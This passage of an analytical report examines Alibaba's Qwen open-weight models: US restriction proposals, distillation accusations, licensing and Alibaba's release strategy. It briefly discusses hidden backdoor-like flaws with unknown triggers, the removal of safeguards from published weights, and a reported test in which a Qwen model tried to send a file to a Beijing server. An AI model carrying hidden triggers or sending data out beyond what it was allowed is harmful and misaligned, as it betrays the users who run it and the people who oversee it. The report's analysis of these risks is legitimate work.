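The House committees, by contrast, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy. Both can be true in a country with millions of companies. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that much of this use is hard to track, so neither side can quantify it.

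### Censorship and security in Qwen itself

Willison, an experienced user, said in May 2025 that Qwen3 "certainly has baked in opinions about the status of Taiwan". One user's observation doesn't show how often Qwen refuses or slants an answer.

Studies of other Chinese models can't substitute for studies of Qwen. Alibaba and DeepSeek operate under the same Chinese rules, but each chooses its own training text and decides how its models should handle sensitive questions. Even a refusal by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both companies trained, could come from either company's training.

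A fair test would compare Qwen's answers with those of a non-Chinese model of similar size, using the same questions in Chinese and English. It would use the downloaded weights, because Alibaba can add filters to its own chatbot that the published files lack. The result would apply only to the version tested, since fine-tuning can remove refusals or introduce new ones.

Censorship also matters less for some uses than for others. It hardly affects a program that extracts totals from invoices, but it could matter a great deal to a news archive or a school, particularly if the model leaves something out instead of refusing to answer, because readers would not notice the omission.

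Hidden security flaws are harder to test for because a tester would have to guess the trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. But two of its most serious examples of cyber risk involve other companies' models. One is a Zhipu model that can build complete attacks by itself, and the other is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. In both, the danger is that criminals use a capable model, not that a company is harmed by its own copy of Qwen.

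### The American case for restriction

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper on Chinese open models, on 23 March 2026. *Two Loops* describes a digital loop, in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption, and a physical loop, in which factories and robots that run on cheap AI produce data for better AI. It cites the models derived from Qwen as evidence of the digital loop. It also argues that American limits on chip exports slow the training of large models but do little to restrict the data from Chinese factories.

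Foreign downloads contribute to these loops only in a limited way, because Alibaba can learn from downloaded copies only through what users choose to publish, such as derivatives, bug reports and papers. The data from factories depends on use inside China, which Hugging Face's download counts measure poorly. Downloads are better evidence for another of Luong's concerns, that the country with the most users will set technical standards.

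The two House committees began their inquiry in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The inquiry drew wide attention in July, and the final report came out on 20 November. In the accompanying press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese models.

The chairmen compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect the same with AI. They say state support lets Chinese companies sell at a loss, and they expect the terms to get worse once customers have built products on the models and leaving has become expensive. They argue that acting early would cost far less.

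This argument about replacement costs is serious, and it doesn't depend on proof of a hidden flaw in Qwen. Huawei is a weaker comparison for ongoing dependence on a supplier, because a telephone network needs spare parts and software updates for years, whereas a company can run the same Qwen files indefinitely without Alibaba. However, an inspector can find a Huawei antenna on a mast but may be unable to recognise a renamed derivative of Qwen.

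The chairmen also worry about what anyone can do with published weights. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. This is also true of American open-weight models, so it is an argument against publishing very capable models in general, and a rule against American companies using Qwen would not address it.

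### The accusation that Alibaba copied American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. DeepSeek, for example, openly trained Qwen models on answers from its own R1. Distillation becomes contentious when a company uses a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that, according to TNW, accuses six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that major Chinese developers collected the models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

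Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) considers distillation a real problem but doubts that it can explain models as close to the American frontier as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chan also credits talent and investment, and notes that distillation is hard to police because the requests look much like ordinary use.

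Qwen's most downloaded models date from September 2024 to late 2025, so distillation can have contributed to its download lead only if Alibaba was already doing it then. For companies that use Qwen, the distillation accusation is mainly a legal risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the US government could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that had stolen technology through distillation.

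American companies have started to defend themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures could slow the development of future Qwen models, but they cannot affect the ones people have already downloaded.

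### The case against restriction

In a July CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, Chan argued that a ban on the models is ultimately impossible to enforce because the weights are freely available online, and that it could conflict with the US constitutional right to free speech. Chan thinks the government could more easily restrict its own agencies and their suppliers.

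Companies also have good reasons to use these models. Chan estimates that they offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and says that customers can adapt them to their own data. If a start-up had to replace Qwen with a closed American model, it would pay more and send its data to another company. The provider could also cut off the start-up's access, which nobody can do to a stored copy of Qwen.

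In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Zhipu released its GLM 5.2 the next day, and its founder publicly lamented the restriction. R Street argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi learn from such episodes to avoid American AI, because Washington can turn it off.

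R Street also questions whether restricting models stops dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. Within weeks, two security companies got comparable results by running several older open-weight models together. R Street concludes that governments can control access to one product, but not to the abilities it has. It recommends better testing of models, voluntary federal guidelines and more work on tracing where models come from.

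Most of this argument concerns limits on American models and general hostility to open models, so it doesn't fully answer the House chairmen. Someone could accept all of it and still want hospitals or power companies to avoid Qwen. Older models' ability to find security holes also doesn't show that a model from an untrusted maker is safe to install. Chan's objection is more directly relevant, but it is also compatible with rules for particular users.

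Both sides want an American alternative. Building one is the House report's first recommendation, because the committees found no American open-weight model that was competitive at the price buyers want. R Street also calls for a strong American open ecosystem, as Lambert has done since 2025. The two sides disagree about what companies should do until an American alternative exists.

### Where the proposals stand

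By late November 2026, the US government had not prohibited private companies from using Qwen, though some departments had banned their own staff from using Chinese models such as DeepSeek. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans wanted the president to back low-cost American models.

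*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI (2026)*, which summarises an Axios report, says that the Commerce Department considered a stronger measure in 2025. It would have added several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The article says that this would effectively cut off American access to their technology. However, the department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and its GLM models were still among the most used on OpenRouter in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that a listing does not cut off access. Zhou found that the government had added no company to the list over distillation by mid-October.

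The newest idea for discouraging the use of Chinese models is to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use them. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed this as a way to avoid a ban, which would anger industry or Beijing. The Jerusalem Post adds that it was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

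Unlike download counts, a disclosure rule would reveal which companies run Qwen. It would still miss companies that don't know a product they bought contains it. It also wouldn't distinguish a company that uses Qwen to sort a few emails from one that could not operate without it.

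## Whether Alibaba will keep publishing its models

Alibaba can stop publishing new Qwen models, though it cannot take back the files people have already copied. On 16 November 2026 it launched its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Less than three weeks later it published a smaller Qwen4 model that anyone can use for free. Its record suggests that it will keep giving away small and medium-sized models and decide case by case on the largest, which matter far less for its download lead than the small ones.

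### What Alibaba gains from free models

Training a model is expensive, and publishing its weights lets competitors sell access to it. In March 2026, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argued that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models. Most companies that build them do so for influence, because one good release can win many users without sales contracts or an advertising campaign.

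Alibaba has a clearer reason than most to keep publishing its models, since it also sells AI through its cloud. In *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) write that Alibaba uses its free models to sell its closed ones, though they caution that a company's exact motives are hard to know. A developer might start with a 4B Qwen model on a laptop and write software around it. If the product later needs a stronger model, Qwen-Max on Alibaba's cloud is an obvious next step, because the developer already knows how the Qwen family behaves.

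Interconnects compares this kind of strategy with Google's. Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser so that no other company could come between it and the users of its search engine, which earned the money. The comparison only partly fits Alibaba, because someone who outgrows a small Qwen model can rent a larger open one from another cloud company, and then Alibaba earns nothing. That gives Alibaba a reason to keep its best models closed.

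Alibaba also gains from developers. *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes a cycle in which more users produce more derivative models, which attract more users. Alibaba also gets some publicity for free, such as *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), a Hugging Face blog post that introduced the new generation to developers on the day the first weights came out.

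Published models probably help with hiring too, because engineers can examine a team's work before they apply. But a public reputation makes it easier for the team's members to leave.

Alibaba puts the benefits to users first in its announcements. According to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, the August releases were meant to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers. Alibaba announced at the same time that its paid Qwen3.8 service would cost customers outside China $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

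### What Alibaba has published and what it has kept

Alibaba was already keeping some models closed before Qwen took the download lead. The table shows its main releases since 2025.

| Date | Weights published | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL, mixed licences | Qwen2.5-Max |
| March 2025 | QwQ-32B, Apache 2.0; Qwen2.5-Omni, mixed licences | |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, Apache 2.0 | |
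| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder, Apache 2.0 | |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-Next, Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus |
| May and June 2026 | | Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, Apache 2.0; Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's own licences | Qwen3.8-Flash |
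| September 2026 | | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
| November 2026 | | Qwen4-Max |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B, Apache 2.0 | |

Alibaba has kept all but one of its strongest models, the Max line, closed. The exception is Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published in August under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls it the first downloadable model of that tier.

Alibaba has become more restrictive with its Omni models, which handle sound as well as text and images. It published Qwen3-Omni under Apache 2.0 in September 2025, but withheld the weights of both Omni models it released in 2026. It also withheld the weights of both Qwen3.7 models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted that Alibaba had normally done this with top-tier Qwen models since late 2025.

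The table also shows a change in model size, which could affect downloads more than any licence. Qwen3.5 included models with fewer than one billion parameters. The three Qwen3.8 models with public weights have 27 billion, 125 billion and 2.4 trillion, and the first open Qwen4 model has 35 billion. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of tracked downloads, and none of these four is that small. Alibaba has promised more Qwen4 models, so smaller ones may still follow. If it stopped making very small models, though, it would give up the part of the market where it is furthest ahead.

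### Junyang Lin's resignation

Junyang Lin, Qwen's technical lead, resigned in early March 2026, shortly after the release of Qwen3.5. Four other team members followed. In January Lin had said publicly that the team was stretched thin and spent most of its resources meeting delivery demands. Lin has since founded an AI start-up in Shanghai, with money from Alibaba's rival Tencent.

Alibaba said it would continue to focus on open source and promised to invest more in AI. Later that month it put its AI work into a new unit, Alibaba Token Hub, under the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The unit includes the team that develops Qwen and the business that sells access to models. This could make the free releases harder to defend inside the company, because the same managers are now responsible for the sales that a free model might replace.

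Interconnects called Qwen the leading family of small, adaptable models that month, but considered its future uncertain because of the departures. Alibaba's releases since then are fairly reassuring. Qwen3.6, released in April, reveals little about the new leadership because much of the work must have been finished before Lin left. Qwen3.8 and Qwen4 are better evidence. Alibaba had published weights from both generations by December, nine months after Lin resigned, and one of them has a new internal design.

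### The licence of the largest Qwen3.8 model

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. A few days earlier, its Chinese rival Moonshot had released Kimi K3, then the largest and best open-weight model. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* treats Alibaba's release as a response to Moonshot. Alibaba published the weights on 12 August, but with two limits.

The free version handles only text, and it always reasons at length before answering. Customers who want the model to read images have to use Alibaba's cloud.

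The other limit is in the licence, which requires a model provider, such as a hosting company, with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months to reach a commercial agreement with Alibaba before offering the model. Five days before the release, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of what large commercial users earned with the model.

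This condition affects more businesses than Meta's old rule for Llama, which applied only to companies with over 700 million monthly users. Alibaba's rule covers the large cloud companies that could otherwise sell its best model without paying to develop it. A researcher or small start-up can still use the weights for free.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under another of its own licences. In Europe, such terms can affect the maker's obligations as well as the user's. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, considers the licence more important than the model's design under the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts makers of some models from part of its documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence, but they can lose that exemption if they add commercial conditions.

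These licences will hardly change Qwen's download total. Very few people can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and Qwen's models above 250B parameters had little success even under Apache 2.0. Two days after the larger model, Alibaba published the more practical Qwen3.8-27B, which accepts image input, under Apache 2.0.

### The status of Qwen4

As of early December 2026, Alibaba has neither published nor promised the weights of Qwen4-Max. In *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean developer forum, 박 (2026) reported that Alibaba's announcement did not mention them. Alibaba said only that smaller models from the same generation would follow as open source. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* likewise reported that small and medium sizes would come out one after another.

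*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships. But Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, so Alibaba has returned to its usual practice of keeping Max models closed. Customers can use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's apps or pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than for its predecessor.

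Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private. In its own test of office tasks, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If the weights were public, another cloud company could sell access to the same model, perhaps at a lower price.

Qwen4-Max is less exceptional in quality. It came first in four of the 16 tests Alibaba published, according to 박. Stan gives it 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures work in a computer's command line, compared with 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Customers who need the strongest open-weight model can already get it from Moonshot, so Alibaba would lose less by publishing Qwen4-Max than if it were clearly ahead. Alibaba could still change its mind, as it did with the Max line in July, but nothing it has said suggests that it will.

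On 4 December, 18 days after the promise of smaller models, Alibaba released the first one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model accepts text, images and video and can take in more than a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that companies anywhere can use it commercially for free, and that its abilities partly match those of the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash.

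A compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B fits on a single graphics card. The model already works with the main programs for running models on servers and home computers, including vLLM and Ollama. Alibaba would have little reason to prepare an open release this carefully if it planned to stop publishing its models.

### Stronger rivals

Qwen has more competition than it did a year ago. Moonshot has followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon has released Ergo, and Interconnects wrote in October that American open weights were "back" after new releases from Meta. Brand and Lambert had already noticed in June that more companies were publishing models. Cohere, a Canadian company, had moved its flagship to Apache 2.0, and the start-up Poolside had made open weights its default.

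Better models do not necessarily take downloads from Qwen. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most important new model in that June survey, and Brand and Lambert found it good enough for everyday work. Yet its early downloads were about the same as those of the older GLM-5. Moonshot's models, like Z.ai's, are too large for most people to run.

A company with a full set of good models under 10 billion parameters, a permissive licence and no approval process would be a more dangerous rival. Google is probably the closest. In March, Interconnects judged Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Ai2's Olmo models to be well below Qwen in quality, but that was before Google released Gemma 4.

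Demand for small models may also grow. Interconnects expects companies to move repetitive tasks from expensive closed models to small open ones that are up to ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. One small model could serve many such tasks, with a different adapter for each. Qwen would benefit at first, because many developers already adapt it. Later, a rival could do well with models that each specialize in one to three tasks, which Interconnects thinks the big makers neglect.

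Qwen could also lose users if they stop trusting it. According to Stan, Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere sells competing models, and a single test does not show how often this happens. Still, a cautious company might choose another model after such a report. The report would have much less effect on the automated systems that load small Qwen models thousands of times a day.

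### Chips and rules on releases

American export controls restrict the chips Alibaba can buy. A shortage would affect its largest models first, because the computation needed to train on each token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses to process it. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion and Qwen4-35B-A3B about three billion, so Qwen4-Max needs roughly 24 times as much computation per token.

A shortage could still affect small models. Developers often distil them from a larger model, so a weaker Max could eventually mean weaker small models.

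Alibaba is reducing its reliance on foreign chips, at least for running models. 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud can serve Qwen4-35B-A3B on Zhenwu chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip business. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this does not show that Alibaba could train its next flagship without foreign chips. A chip shortage could be a reason to publish more weights, since people who run Qwen on their own machines do not use Alibaba's machines.

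Chinese rules could also affect whether Alibaba keeps publishing its models. In October, Interconnects described new regulatory controls in the United States and China and growing uncertainty for open models. The most detailed Chinese proposal so far comes from a company, DeepSeek, whose policy sets out when it would withhold weights. DeepSeek posted the policy on 3 December and had taken it off its website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

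DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. For each danger, it compares a new model with existing ones:

| Level | The new model's abilities | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Normal safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the most advanced models of any kind | Further risk analysis and approval by an internal committee |
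| L3 | At least equal to the most advanced models | The same, plus proof of a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters it uses on its own service, because people who download a model do not get those filters. 刘 (2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company still supports open weights. 刘 doubts whether any company will keep such rules when they conflict with its business interests.

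The policy does not apply to Alibaba. A similar policy from the Chinese government might delay or prevent the release of a future Qwen-Max. But a 4B model would almost certainly fall under L1, so most of Qwen's downloads would be unaffected. Only a much broader rule, such as a ban on publishing any weights abroad, would directly threaten Qwen's lead.

### Why the download count would react slowly

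If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Qwen would probably keep its lead for a long time, because automated systems and many companies keep using the models they started with.

Meta released no small Llama model in 2025, yet Llama's downloads held steady until at least February 2026. Other measures of Llama's use fell much sooner. Its share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, and a year later no Llama model was among OpenRouter's ten leading open models.

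A simple calculation shows the effect for Qwen. Suppose Alibaba's own language models start from 280 million downloads a month, roughly their level in September 2026, and lose 5% every month because no new ones appear. After t months, monthly downloads would be

M(t) = 280 million × 0.95ᵗ

After a year, Qwen would still have about 151 million downloads a month, close to the 153.6 million that made news in April, and would have added 2.4 billion to its total. The 5% monthly decline is only an assumption, and Llama's downloads did not fall in a comparable period.

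Alibaba could end the count more abruptly by deleting its pages on Hugging Face. Programs that load Qwen from there would fail unless they had a saved copy. But the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so other people could legally upload the same files, and new downloads would be credited to their accounts. Alibaba would damage its reputation and gain very little.

Downloads of new models indicate changes in demand earlier than total downloads do. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 5.0 million downloads in its first 30 days. Its successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has the same size and licence, so its download count in early January 2027 will be a fairly direct test of whether developers still want Alibaba's latest models.
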